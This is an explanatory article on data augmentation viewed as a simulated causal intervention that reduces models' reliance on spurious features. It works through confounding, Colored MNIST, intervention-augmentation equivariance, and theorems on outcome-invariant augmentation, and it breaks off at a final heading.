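# Data augmentation as a simulated causal intervention on spurious features

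## Spurious features, interventions and counterfactuals

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples to a machine-learning model's training data. An engineer might rotate a photograph, shift its colours, or swap "he" for "she" in a sentence, while keeping the label, which is the answer the model should give. The usual aim is to get more data with little effort. One line of research uses augmentation more specifically to stop models from relying on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not once conditions change. On this view, a good alteration works like an experiment in which the engineer sets the spurious feature independently of the label and leaves whatever determines the label unchanged.

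*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts. A neural network trained on such photographs to tell the two animals apart fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it reached a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

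The cow example has a real precedent in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial recognition service a picture of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were about water, shore and the absence of people. They also tested a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It made errors on 19% of images from the camera locations it had trained on and 41% of images from new locations with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double, so the surrounding landscape cannot account for all of the gap. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes recent models that may still rely on the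 background even when the object is missing.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to make its average error on the training data as small as possible. The model can reduce that error by using either a cow's outline or the grass under it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model will favour a spurious feature when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn, and green is much easier to pick out than an animal seen from an arbitrary angle. Testing often fails to reveal that the model relies on the grass, because engineers commonly shuffle their data before setting some aside for the test, which leaves the test cows in the same pastures as the training cows.

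### The hidden confounder

Statistics alone can't distinguish the grass as spurious from the outline as genuine, because both are correlated with the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) call an association spurious when it arises from confounding, for example from a common cause, rather than from a causal path between the feature and the label.

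Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, draw this as a graph with six variables, in which an arrow means "causes":

- c, the hidden confounder, such as the country where someone took the photograph, with arrows to d and y
- d, the domain (the source or setting of the data, here the landscape), with an arrow to h_d
- y, the label (the animal), with an arrow to h_y
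- h_d, the features that the domain produces, such as the colours and textures of the ground
- h_y, the features that the label produces, such as the animal's shape
- x, the finished image, which receives arrows from both h_d and h_y

No arrow joins the landscape d and the animal y, but they are associated through the backdoor path d ← c → y, which runs backwards from the landscape to the country c and then forwards to the animal. Ground colour h_d is a descendant of d, so it is also associated with y and predicts the animal.

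A confounder can make two variables strongly correlated even when neither influences the other. Suppose half the photographs in a collection come from Switzerland, where 90% of the animals are cows and 90% of the landscapes are pasture, and half come from Egypt, where both figures are 10%. The remaining landscapes are desert, and within each country animal and landscape are independent. In the pooled collection, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41% of photographs show cows in pastures, and 50% show pastures. A pasture therefore contains a cow 82% of the time and a desert only 18%, although landscape has no influence on species in either country.

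### Interventions

Suppose the photographers now toss a coin for each animal to decide whether to move it to a pasture or a desert. The country no longer affects the landscape, so the arrow from c to d disappears, and an animal in a pasture is a cow with probability one half, the same as in a desert. In symbols, p(y | do(d)) = p(y), where "do" marks a variable that someone has set rather than observed. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives an everyday example of the same contrast: open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it.

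The general definition of an intervention uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, in any of several ways, and leaves the rest unchanged.

An intervention can replace a variable's value with a fixed one. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, give the example of a barometer on an espresso machine, whose reading normally indicates the pressure in the boiler. Breaking the barometer and forcing its reading to zero does not change the pressure. The replacement can also be random noise, as with the photographers' coin. Both are "hard" interventions, which cut the variable off from its causes. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) defines a "soft" intervention as one in which the original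 causes keep their influence; *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) also uses the name "mechanism change". For example, if Swiss photographers went into the mountains more often and the share of pasture fell from 90% to 60%, the country would still affect the landscape, and the backdoor path would stay open.

A small model from Arjovsky and colleagues makes the definition concrete, and it also shows that a feature can be spurious without any confounder:

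X₁ := N₁  
Y := X₁ + N_Y  
X₂ := Y + N₂

The task is to predict Y from X₁, its cause, and X₂, its effect. The noise terms N₁ and N_Y have variance σ², and N₂ has variance 1. When σ² is 10, the predictor with the least squared error gives X₁ a weight of 1/11 and X₂ a weight of 10/11, because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. When σ² is 20, the weights are 1/21 and 20/21. If an intervention sets X₂ to a million, both predictors give wildly wrong values for Y. Predicting Y as X₁ gives a larger error in training, but no intervention on X₁ or X₂ increases that error.

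### Counterfactuals

An intervention concerns what would happen across a population, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular past case if one variable had been different and everything it does not cause had stayed the same. Schölkopf and colleagues' example of an interventional question is how the probability of heart failure changes if a patient takes up regular exercise, and their example of a counterfactual question is whether a given patient would have suffered heart failure had they started exercising a year earlier.

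Kaddour and colleagues describe the three standard steps for answering the counterfactual question: abduction, action and prediction. For an observation from the model above with X₁ = 2, Y = 3 and X₂ = 3.5, abduction recovers the noise values N_Y = 1 and N₂ = 0.5. To find out what would have happened had X₁ been 0, the action step replaces the equation for X₁ with X₁ = 0. Prediction then runs the remaining equations with the recovered noise, which gives Y = 1 and X₂ = 1.5. Had X₂ been 0 instead, Y would still have been 3, because X₂ does not cause Y.

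In photographs of cows, an intervention that sets the background to desert and samples new images would give many different cows in deserts. The counterfactual of a single photograph would instead show the same cow in the same pose with a desert behind it.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

In Ilse and colleagues' graph, the animal causes the image, so a classifier that predicts the animal from the image works against the arrows. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call this anticausal prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. In their handwriting example, a person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand, and the classifier must infer the intention from the ink. Causal prediction follows the arrows from cause to effect, as in their example of predicting from a genomic sequence how a cell will splice it, meaning which pieces it will cut out and which it will join.

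The causal direction between input and label affects what stays stable. In the causal case, the rule from input to label is the mechanism, and it has no reason to change just because the inputs do. In the anticausal case, the stable mechanism runs from label to input, and the best guess of the label from the input depends on how common each label is. For example, a smudged stroke that could be a 1 or a 7 is more likely to be a 7 in a batch of mostly 7s.

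The causal direction of a real task is less obvious than these examples suggest. Arjovsky and colleagues close their paper with a dialogue in which one student argues that most image classification is causal, because a person made the label by looking at the pixels. The other student replies with an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy of the same patient, not from the image. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) applies much the same test to language tasks, sorting them by whether the text or the label came first during data collection, and finds that some data sets mix the two. A "causal feature" is a feature tied to the label by a mechanism that stays the same when conditions change, whether the feature causes the label or the label causes the feature.

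### Colored MNIST

Photographs of cows do not permit exact sums. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built an artificial task from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The construction has three steps:

1. Each image gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random quarter of these labels flip, which gives the final label.
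3. Each digit gets a colour, red or green, that matches the final label except for a random share of mismatches. The share is 20% in one training domain, 10% in another and 90% in the test domain.

A classifier that uses only shape is right whenever the label was not flipped, so it scores 75% in every domain. A classifier that uses only colour scores 80% and 90% in the two training domains. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports 30,000 images in each training domain, so the colour classifier's average training accuracy is 85%. Its test accuracy is 10%, far worse than guessing.

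A classifier cannot do better in training by combining colour and shape than by following colour alone. Over the pooled training data, colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of images, and the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%, so it is best to follow colour whenever they disagree. Doing so would give 85% accuracy in training and 10% at test. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way came close, with 87.4% and 17.1%. The two extra points in training presumably come from memorising individual images, and the seven extra points at test suggest that shape still had some influence. The same kind of network scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test when it saw only greyscale images.

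Colored MNIST does not quite fit the confounder graph. As Ilse and colleagues note, the original digit causes the final label, while the label and the domain together cause the colour. A definition of spuriousness limited to confounding would therefore exclude colour, even though colour predicts the label badly at test time. Colour is spurious because its link to the label changes between domains. Changing the rate of colour-label mismatches from 20% to 10% to 90% is a soft intervention on that link. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) adds a variant with a confounder, in which the random draw that decides whether a label flips also influences the colour.

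### Two kinds of edit

An example can be altered in two ways so that a spurious feature stops predicting the label, and *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes both as counterfactuals. The first is the input as it would have been if a causally irrelevant property had been different, such as a patient's record written in the style of another hospital, with the diagnosis unchanged. The second is the input as it would have been if the label had been different and every other influence on the input had stayed the same. Kaushik and colleagues obtained the second kind by paying people to rewrite film reviews from negative to positive, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes.

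| Edit | What changes | What stays | Association it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving | The spurious feature: the cow's pasture becomes a desert | The causal features and the label | Spurious feature and label, because the same label now occurs with different values of the feature |
| Label-flipping | The causal features, just enough to make another label correct, and the label with them: a negative film review becomes positive | The spurious features, such as the film's genre | Spurious feature and label, because the same value of the feature now occurs with different labels |

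Both edits break the same association between the spurious feature and the label. In Colored MNIST, for example, one edit adds a copy of every training image in the other colour and keeps the label. The other adds a copy that keeps the colour but changes a low digit to a high one, or the reverse, and flips the label. With either edit, colour matches the label in 85% of the originals and 15% of the copies, which is half of the enlarged set. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time, so the classifier with the lowest average error now uses shape alone.

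## How an augmentation can stand in for an intervention

The photographers who tossed a coin for each animal could break the link between landscape and species because they intervened before taking the picture. An engineer who receives the finished photographs can't do this. Ilse and colleagues argue that the engineer can still alter the photographs to produce data that look as if someone had intervened, and they give a condition that the alteration must meet.

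### Three places to break the link

Leaving out the noise terms, their graph corresponds to five equations:

d := f_D(c)  
y := f_Y(c)  
h_d := f_Hd(d)  
h_y := f_Hy(y)  
x := f_X(h_d, h_y)

As before, h_d is the look of the ground and h_y is the animal's shape. The last function, f_X, covers every step from the scene to the stored picture x.

The photographers' coin flip replaces the first equation. Replacing the equation for h_d instead, for example by carrying sand to a pasture, works equally well because the landscape affects the image only through h_d. Either way, the ground's appearance no longer depends on the country, but both interventions have to be carried out physically during data collection.

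The remaining option is to leave all five equations alone and alter x. Under the intervention do(h_d = ξ), where ξ is a random value drawn without regard to the country or the animal, c, y and h_y arise as before, and the image is f_X(ξ, h_y). A program can simulate this by turning each existing image f_X(h_d, h_y) into f_X(ξ, h_y) and keeping the label. The labels and shapes in the existing images came from the same equations, and ξ comes from the same random source, so the altered images and their labels follow exactly the distribution p(x, y | do(h_d)). Ilse and colleagues ask only that they "closely resemble" samples from it, which is sensible because few programs could redraw the ground perfectly.

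In the Swiss and Egyptian collection, 82% of the pasture images showed a cow. Choosing every background anew by coin toss lowers this to 50% if the altered images replace the originals. Keeping the originals and adding one randomized copy of each gives 66%, the average of the two. Keeping the originals and adding a copy of each with the opposite background, as in the Colored MNIST example, gives 50%.

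### The condition

Ilse and colleagues call their condition intervention-augmentation equivariance:

aug(f_X(h_d, h_y)) = f_X(do(h_d), h_y)

On the left, the world produces an image from the original features and the engineer then applies the alteration, aug. On the right, someone first changes the spurious features, which is the step written do(h_d), and the world then produces an image from the changed h_d and the original h_y. The condition holds if every random alteration the engineer might use has a matching random intervention that makes the two sides equal. Drawn as a diagram, the two sides are two routes from the top left corner to the bottom right:

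```
(h_d, h_y)       --- f_X --->   x
     |                          |
     do                        aug
     v                          v
(do(h_d), h_y)   --- f_X --->   x_aug
```

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes when both routes end at the same place.

A two-pixel camera can show how the condition holds or fails. Let the readings be x₁ = h_d + h_y and x₂ = h_d − h_y. With h_d = 3 and h_y = 1, the image is (4, 2). Raising h_d to 5 before the exposure gives (6, 4), and so does adding 2 to both pixels afterwards, so that augmentation satisfies the condition. Adding 2 to the first pixel alone gives (6, 2), the image that h_d = 4 and h_y = 2 would have produced, so this augmentation unintentionally changes the causal feature h_y. One can't tell this from the pixels alone without knowing something about f_X, and Ilse and colleagues accept that their approach needs strong assumptions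 about how the data were generated.

### Rotations and hue shifts

For one family of alterations the condition follows from a short calculation. A group, in the mathematical sense, is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all the rotations of a flat picture. Write g·x for the result of applying the transformation g to the image x, and suppose that g can also act on the features. Then

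aug(x) = g·f_X(h_d, h_y) = f_X(g·h_d, g·h_y) = f_X(g·h_d, h_y)

The second equality assumes that f_X is equivariant, meaning that transforming the features and then generating the image gives the same result as generating the image and then transforming it. For example, rotating a sheet of paper and then scanning it gives the same picture as scanning it and then rotating the scan. The third equality assumes that the transformation leaves the causal features unchanged, i.e. g·h_y = h_y.

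Ilse and colleagues observe that most common augmentations have this form. A random rotation draws g from the group of rotations in the plane. So does a random hue shift, because hue is an angle on the colour wheel. Shuffling the red, green and blue channels draws g from the group of permutations of three things. If the angle of a handwritten digit is the spurious feature and its shape is the causal one, a rotation changes the angle without changing the shape.

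No such simple operation turns a pasture into a desert. A hue shift, for example, changes the green of the grass but not its texture. For these changes, engineers use models that generate images. Kaddour and colleagues describe one, by Sauer and colleagues, that separates foreground from background and can place a cow on a beach. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* tests text-to-image generators for the same purpose. With a generator, the equation holds only if the model changes the scenery without altering the cow.

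### Where the condition fails

A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. In upright handwriting, the position of the loop, below or above the stem, distinguishes the two digits, so orientation belongs to h_y as well as h_d. Rotation therefore changes h_y, and the last step of the calculation fails.

If an upside-down 6 counts as a 6 because somebody wrote it as one, the equation holds, since writing the digit upside down and rotating the scan give the same image. But f_X(180°, six) and f_X(0°, nine) are then the same image too, so no classifier can recover the label from it. An engineer may therefore simulate an intervention perfectly and still ruin the task, if the intervention removes the evidence for the label.

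Handwritten 6s and 9s evidently differ in more than orientation. If every 9 were exactly a rotated 6, a network trained on digits at all angles could not tell them apart, and its accuracy on ten equally common digits could not exceed 90%. Ilse and colleagues' network, trained with random rotations over the full circle, averaged 95.9%. Still, *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) reports that networks trained on sideways digits had trouble with 6s and 9s when classifying upright and upside-down digits.

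Photographs of everyday objects raise a similar problem. *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019) found that adding rotated copies under the original label significantly lowered accuracy on three standard image collections. But when each rotation of a digit had its own label, even a linear classifier separated rotated 6s and 9s with 1.1% error, so rotation is not necessarily harmful in itself.

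Colour shifts fail in the same way on tasks where colour defines the class. If the label is whether a tomato is ripe, a hue shift that turns a red tomato green adds a green tomato labelled "ripe" to the training set. No intervention on the background or the lighting would have produced that tomato, so the equation has no valid right-hand side. The same hue shift is harmless in Colored MNIST, where colour doesn't affect the digit's shape.

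*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) presents Augerino, a method that learns how widely to rotate images while it learns to classify them. It widens the range until rotations start to raise the training error, as they do when a 6 is turned far enough to resemble a 9. In one experiment, the network was trained to predict the angle of randomly tilted faces, so rotating an image changed the correct answer. Augerino shrank its range of rotations to 0.003 radians, about a sixth of a degree. Training error can reveal when an augmentation destroys information about the label, but it is a much poorer guide to which features are spurious, because using a spurious feature also lowers training error.

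### Why many random copies

Each altered photograph is a counterfactual of one particular cow, but augmentation is meant to imitate an intervention on the whole collection. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) connects the two through the steps of abduction, action and prediction. In an ordinary counterfactual, the action step sets the new value to a constant. If it instead draws the value from a distribution, the procedure yields the error that a model minimises when it trains on augmented data.

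Ilse and colleagues make the same connection when they say that generating many copies of each image "marginalises" over the counterfactuals, which means averaging over all possible values of h_d. There is also a second average, over the photographs. Extra copies cannot make up for a collection with few animals, because a thousand copies of one picture show the same cow in a thousand settings.

An engineer could instead set h_d to one fixed value, for instance by turning every digit upright. That would also stop orientation from predicting the label, but it requires knowing how far each digit is tilted, and h_d is usually unobserved. Random rotation doesn't require this knowledge. If the angle of rotation is drawn uniformly from the full circle, the digit's final orientation is also uniformly distributed, whatever its original tilt. Ilse and colleagues mention methods that estimate h_d for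 each image and then standardise it, such as colour normalisation, and report that they seem to perform worse than random perturbation. One likely reason is that errors in the estimate leave some of the original feature behind. Conversion to greyscale is a partial exception because it removes hue without estimating it, though red and green can still become different shades of grey.

Satisfying the equation protects the causal features, but to break the spurious link an engineer must also randomise h_d thoroughly. Suppose all the 3s in a collection are upright and all the 7s tilt by 30°. If the engineer turns each image by at most 10° either way, the 3s lie between −10° and 10° and the 7s between 20° and 40°, so the angle still identifies the digit without error. The equation holds for these small rotations because each has a matching change in h_d. It even holds for an alteration that does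 nothing, if the matching intervention may also do nothing.

A small random rotation is a soft intervention, because the original angle still has some influence on the final one. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) treat augmentation in general as a soft intervention in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. They require only that the alteration not change the true function from input to outcome, and they argue that accounts based on counterfactuals need stronger assumptions, such as a known causal graph.

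### An experiment with known features

With real images, nobody can say exactly which features an augmentation has changed. Ilse and colleagues therefore built a synthetic task in which the confounder c, the domain d, the label y, and the features h_d and h_y are all five-dimensional vectors. Random matrices map c to d and y, d to h_d, and y to h_y, with a little noise (standard deviation 0.1) added at each step. The input x concatenates h_d and h_y, and a linear regression predicts the sum of the five components of y.

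At test time they drew d at random, independently of c, and left the matrices unchanged, so h_d was no longer related to the label. The augmentation added random numbers between −10 and 10 to chosen dimensions of the training inputs. They varied how many dimensions of h_d and of h_y received this noise, and repeated each setting 50 times.

A version with one dimension of each kind, and with every matrix replaced by the number 1, is small enough to solve exactly:

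| Training inputs | Weight on h_d | Weight on h_y | Squared error at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, no added noise | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| h_y only | none | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Noise added to h_d | 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Noise added to h_y | 0.98 | 0.0009 | 1.98 |
| Noise added to both | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Ordinary training gives h_d a quarter of the weight because including it lowers the training error slightly, from 0.0099 with h_y alone to 0.0075. At test, that weight makes the error thirteen times larger than it needs to be. Adding noise to h_d makes it a much weaker predictor than h_y, so the regression gives it almost no weight. The noisy feature still depends on its original causes, because the noise is added to the original value and does not replace it.

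The full experiment gave the same result in the comparable case. When Ilse and colleagues added noise to all five dimensions of h_d and none of h_y, the test error matched that of a regression trained only on h_y, which was the lowest of all.

Augmenting only some of the spurious dimensions helps less, because the model can still use the others. In the small version, suppose that h_d consists of two noisy readings of d. Ordinary training then has a test error of 0.17. Augmenting one reading with noise lowers the error only to 0.13, because the regression shifts its weight to the other reading. Augmenting both lowers it to 0.0099. Similarly, if an augmentation randomises the colour of the grass but not its texture, the model can still use the texture.

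Ilse and colleagues also trained models with noise on some of the h_y dimensions, and the error rose, as expected. But they report that it stayed below the error of ordinary training on all ten features as long as at least three dimensions of h_d received noise. They say this directly after describing the models with noise on h_y, so three is not the minimum when the causal features are intact, and fewer may be enough. The proportion of three out of five also may not hold for other tasks, because it comes from one family of random matrices and one size of noise.

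They conclude from it only that an augmentation that damages causal features can still beat no augmentation. It does so when weakening the spurious features restores more of the usable signal than the damage destroys. In the last two rows of the table, the damage outweighs the gain. With noise on both features, the error is about seven times that of ordinary training. With noise on h_y alone, the regression relies almost entirely on h_d, and its error is about twice that of always guessing the average.

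The experimenters could count the dimensions they had covered because they had built the data themselves. In a real application, as Ilse and colleagues acknowledge, there is usually no way to check that an augmentation changes every feature caused by the domain, or that it leaves unchanged the features caused by the label. Their algorithm selects augmentations by how well they hide the domain from a classifier, but a person still has to list the candidates.

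## When augmentation provably reduces reliance on spurious features

Ilse and colleagues' condition specifies when altered data look as if someone had intervened, but not how much a model gains from training on them. Akbar and colleagues prove how much linear models gain.

### Changing the mechanism behind the input

Their model has two equations:

X := τ(Y, C, N_X)  
Y := f(X) + ε(C) + N_Y

X is the input, Y is the outcome, C is a hidden confounder, and the N terms are noise. The aim is to learn f, where f(X) is the part of Y that X causes. Ordinary training mixes f(X) up with ε(C) because C also influences X.

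Y appears in the first equation because the outcome may feed back into the input. In Colored MNIST, for example, the image determines the label and the label determines the image's colour. Akbar and colleagues assume that such loops settle into a unique stable state. The Colored MNIST loop does so within five steps because colour has no effect on f.

An alteration g is outcome-invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x. Suppose an engineer draws a random outcome-invariant alteration G for each example and trains on the pairs (GX, Y). Replacing τ with Gτ in the first equation would make the data-generating process itself produce the altered inputs. The outcomes would stay the same, because f(GX) = f(X) and the confounder and noise would not change. The two procedures therefore give the same joint distribution of inputs, outcomes, alterations and confounders, so the augmentation acts as a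 soft intervention. This argument does not require f to be linear.

### The theorem and a worked example

The proof that augmentation helps does require linearity. Akbar and colleagues take f to be a weighted sum of the inputs, make all the variables Gaussian, and let the augmentation add Gaussian noise only in directions that f ignores. They measure a predictor h by its causal excess risk, written CER. This is the squared error that h makes beyond the error of f itself, when the inputs have their original distribution but no longer depend on the confounder. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the original inputs,

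CER(h) = (h − f)ᵀ Σ (h − f)

Their Theorem 3 is the inequality

CER(h_aug) ≤ CER(h_ord)

where h_ord comes from ordinary training and h_aug from training on the augmented data. The error under intervention never rises. It falls strictly unless the augmentation direction is orthogonal to the confounded part of the input, which in their notation is E[GX | G] ⊥ E[X | ξ], with ξ = ε(C) + N_Y.

The reason is visible in the formulas for the weights:

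h_ord = f + Σ⁻¹ E[Xξ]  
h_aug = f + (Σ + Σ_G)⁻¹ E[Xξ]

The added noise, with covariance Σ_G, is independent of ξ, so it increases the variance of the input without changing the covariance between the input and ξ. With one feature, the error in the weight is this covariance divided by the variance, so the noise shrinks the error. With several features, a change of coordinates turns the comparison into a set of such fractions.

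A small example shows the sizes involved. Let x₁ and C be independent with variance 1, and let

x₂ := C + noise of variance 0.25  
Y := x₁ + C + noise

The true function is x₁ alone. Ordinary training gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8, because x₂ helps predict C. The table leaves out the noise in Y, which no predictor can remove.

| Noise added during training | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Error on data like the training data | Excess error under intervention |
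|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Variance 1, on x₂ | 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Variance 9, on x₂ | 1 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Any variance, on an unrelated x₃ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Variance 1, on x₁ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

Noise on x₂ removes nearly all of the excess error, but it quadruples the error on data like the training data. If conditions never change, ordinary training is the better choice. Noise on x₃ satisfies the invariance condition but has no effect, so keeping the outcome fixed is safe in this setting but not enough to help. Noise on x₁ breaks the condition, so the theorem no longer applies.

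When inputs are correlated, the condition for equality needs a small correction. The algebra of the proof shows that the error stays the same exactly when the augmentation direction is orthogonal to h_ord − f, the error in the ordinary weights. Suppose x₃ records the noise in x₂. Since x₃ is unrelated to C, the printed condition implies that adding noise to it changes nothing. But x₂ − x₃ equals C exactly, so ordinary training gives the two features weights of 1 and −1, with an excess error of 1. Adding noise of variance 1 to x₃ lowers this to 0.81. Augmenting a feature can therefore change the error even when the feature is uncorrelated with the confounder, because ordinary training can still give it the wrong weight.

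The theorem also covers only the total error, not each weight. Suppose the confounder also influences the causal feature, so that x₁ := A + C, where A is independent of C and has variance 1. Ordinary training then gives weights of 1.17 on x₁ and 0.67 on x₂. Adding very strong noise to x₂ changes them to 1.5 and 0. The excess error falls from 0.83 to 0.50, as the theorem implies, but the weight on x₁ is now further from its true value of 1. This happens because x₂ was a rough measurement of C, which helped the regression separate the effect of x₁ from that of C.

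### Augmentation parameters as instruments

Economists often use instrumental variables to handle hidden confounders. Suppose we want to know how the price of cigarettes affects sales, when unrecorded attitudes to smoking influence both. A tax on cigarettes shifts the price. If the tax has no other connection with sales, any change in sales associated with the tax must come through the price. The usual method, two-stage least squares, first predicts the price from the tax and then regresses sales on the predicted price.

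An instrumental variable (IV) must influence the input, be independent of the confounder, affect the outcome Y only through the input, and carry some information about Y. The random parameter G of an augmentation, such as a rotation angle, meets the first three requirements because a computer draws it at random and applies it to the input. It fails the fourth because an outcome-invariant augmentation has no effect on Y. Akbar and colleagues therefore call G "IV-like".

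In the example, G is the noise added to x₂. The outcome does not vary with G, so instrumental-variable regression correctly sets the weight on x₂ to zero, but it leaves the weight on x₁ completely undetermined. Akbar and colleagues solve this by minimising a sum of two errors on the augmented data:

R_IV(h) + α R(h)

R is the ordinary prediction error, and R_IV is the instrumental-variable error, which here penalises a predictor whose output moves with G. The number α sets the balance between them. If the added noise has variance v, the weight on x₂ becomes

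1 / (1.25 + v(1 + 1/α))

With v = 1 and α = 1/8 this is 1/10.25, or about 0.10, which is what noise of variance 9 gave without the penalty. Akbar and colleagues prove more generally that the method minimises the largest error that any alteration could cause, within a set whose squared size is 1 + 1/α times the variance of the original augmentation. Mild random augmentation with the penalty thus acts like a worst-case augmentation from a larger set. In a linear model, adding more noise could achieve the same result, so the penalty is probably most useful for alterations that cannot be made stronger, such as shifting a digit already near the edge of the picture.

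### Simulations and real data

Akbar and colleagues tested the method on simulated linear data with 32 input features and 2,048 samples. They kept the augmented data the same size as the original, so no improvement could come from extra examples. Ordinary training did worse as the confounding grew stronger. Augmentation brought the weights closer to their true values, and the penalty brought them closer still, with intermediate values of α working best. Instrumental-variable regression without the ordinary error term was unstable.

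The simulation favored augmentation because it covered all 31 directions that the true function ignores, leaving only the length and sign of the true weight vector unknown. But the pattern was the same when each direction was kept with a probability of two thirds.

Their main test on real measurements used an optical device built for studying confounding. A laptop screen shows 3 × 3-pixel images, a webcam records them, and a photodiode measures the light as a voltage. A hidden variable controls two lamps, one shining on the webcam and one on the photodiode. The task is to predict the voltage from the recorded image. Since the experimenters know the hidden variable, they can estimate the true function and compare each method with it.

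The table gives average scores over 12 data sets of 1,000 samples, and lower is better. The score is CER(h) / (CER(h) + CER(h₀)), where h₀ ignores the image and always predicts the average voltage. A perfect predictor scores 0, and h₀ scores 0.5. In the third row, α is the value that brings the length of the weight vector closest to an estimate of its true length.

| Method | Rotations and flips | Shuffled pixels | Gaussian noise | All together |
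|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Augmentation | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.513 |
| Augmentation with penalty | 0.623 | 0.527 | 0.639 | 0.509 |
| Augmentation with instrumental-variable regression only | 0.689 | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.640 |

Augmentation clearly improved on ordinary training. Shuffling the pixels, which keeps the total light the same, worked better than adding noise, which changes it. The evidence that the penalty helps is much weaker, because its scores differ from those of augmentation alone by less than one standard error in every column. Every average in the table is above 0.5, so even the best method did no better on average than ignoring the image.

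On Colored MNIST, Akbar and colleagues found that augmentation substantially outperformed ordinary training, and that adding the penalty, with α chosen by cross-validation, gave the best overall result. Their augmentation slightly changed hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. They write that these changes do not directly manipulate colour, the spurious feature, but changing the hue changes the colour. The experiment is therefore better evidence that perturbing a known spurious feature helps than that unrelated perturbations help.

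Akbar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory requires exact outcome invariance, which nobody can verify from observational data alone, so the assumption has to be based on knowledge of the subject. An engineer who doesn't know which features are spurious could try what they call "carpet bombing", applying every available outcome-invariant augmentation in the hope that some of them change a spurious feature. They argue that this should do no worse than ordinary training.

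### Nonlinear models and approximate invariance

In *Symmetry-Informed Causal Partial Identification*, Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of linearity and find that augmentation can increase the error. Augmentation still acts as a soft intervention, and the confounding bias over the altered inputs is never larger than the original bias over the unaltered inputs. But people will use the model on unaltered inputs, where the bias that remains after augmentation may be larger than the original bias.

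Let r be the mean square of the remaining bias over the original inputs, divided by its mean square over the altered inputs. Let σ² and σ̃² be the lowest achievable training errors before and after augmentation. Then

CER(h_ord) − CER(h_aug) = r(σ̃² − σ²) + (1 − r) CER(h_ord)

The first term is never negative, because altering an input at random cannot make it more informative about the outcome. The second term, called the "wild-card", is negative when r is greater than 1. Calculating r generally requires knowing f.

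In the worked example, halving x₂ in every training example is outcome-invariant, since the true function ignores x₂, but it increases the model's reliance on x₂. Halving destroys no information, so σ̃² = σ², and the regression doubles the weight on x₂ to 1.6. On unaltered inputs, the excess error rises from 0.8 to 3.2. Fading the colours of all training images by half carries a similar risk, because the network may learn to respond strongly to faint colours and then respond too strongly to full ones.

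In the appendix to the 2026 paper, Akbar and colleagues describe a large class of augmentations that avoid the problem. If the alterations form a compact group, such as the rotations of a picture, and the engineer makes each equally likely, then r = 1 and the wild-card term vanishes. This also holds for nonlinear models if the model class is rich enough. For example, flipping the sign of x₂ with probability one half reduces its weight to zero. The excess error falls from 0.8 to 0, and the lowest training error rises from 0.2 to 1.

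The two changes are equal in size, and the formula shows that they always are when r = 1. A rise in training error can therefore measure how much an augmentation has helped, but only if the outcome is invariant. With Augerino's rotated 6s, a rise in training error was a sign of damage.

When alterations preserve the outcome only approximately, Akbar and colleagues (2026) bound the effect instead of giving a single estimate. They use partial identification, which assumes a limit on the strength of the confounding and calculates the interval of all effects compatible with the data. Augmentation can narrow this interval. If the original interval is valid and the alteration changes the true function by at most ε, widening the augmented interval by ε on each side ensures that it contains the true effect. Taking its overlap with the original interval then gives a result that is never wider than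 the original. The user must supply both ε and the limit on confounding.

They tried this on a variant of Colored MNIST in which a hidden variable both tints the image and corrupts the label. The augmentation again included changes of hue. Across 2,000 test images, augmentation narrowed the average interval by 19% and lowered the worst-case error by 35%. Also treating the augmentation parameters as instruments raised these reductions to 29% and 47%. The share of intervals that contained the true value fell slightly, from 99.3% without augmentation to 98.9% with it and 98.0% with the instruments.

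### Requiring the output to stay the same

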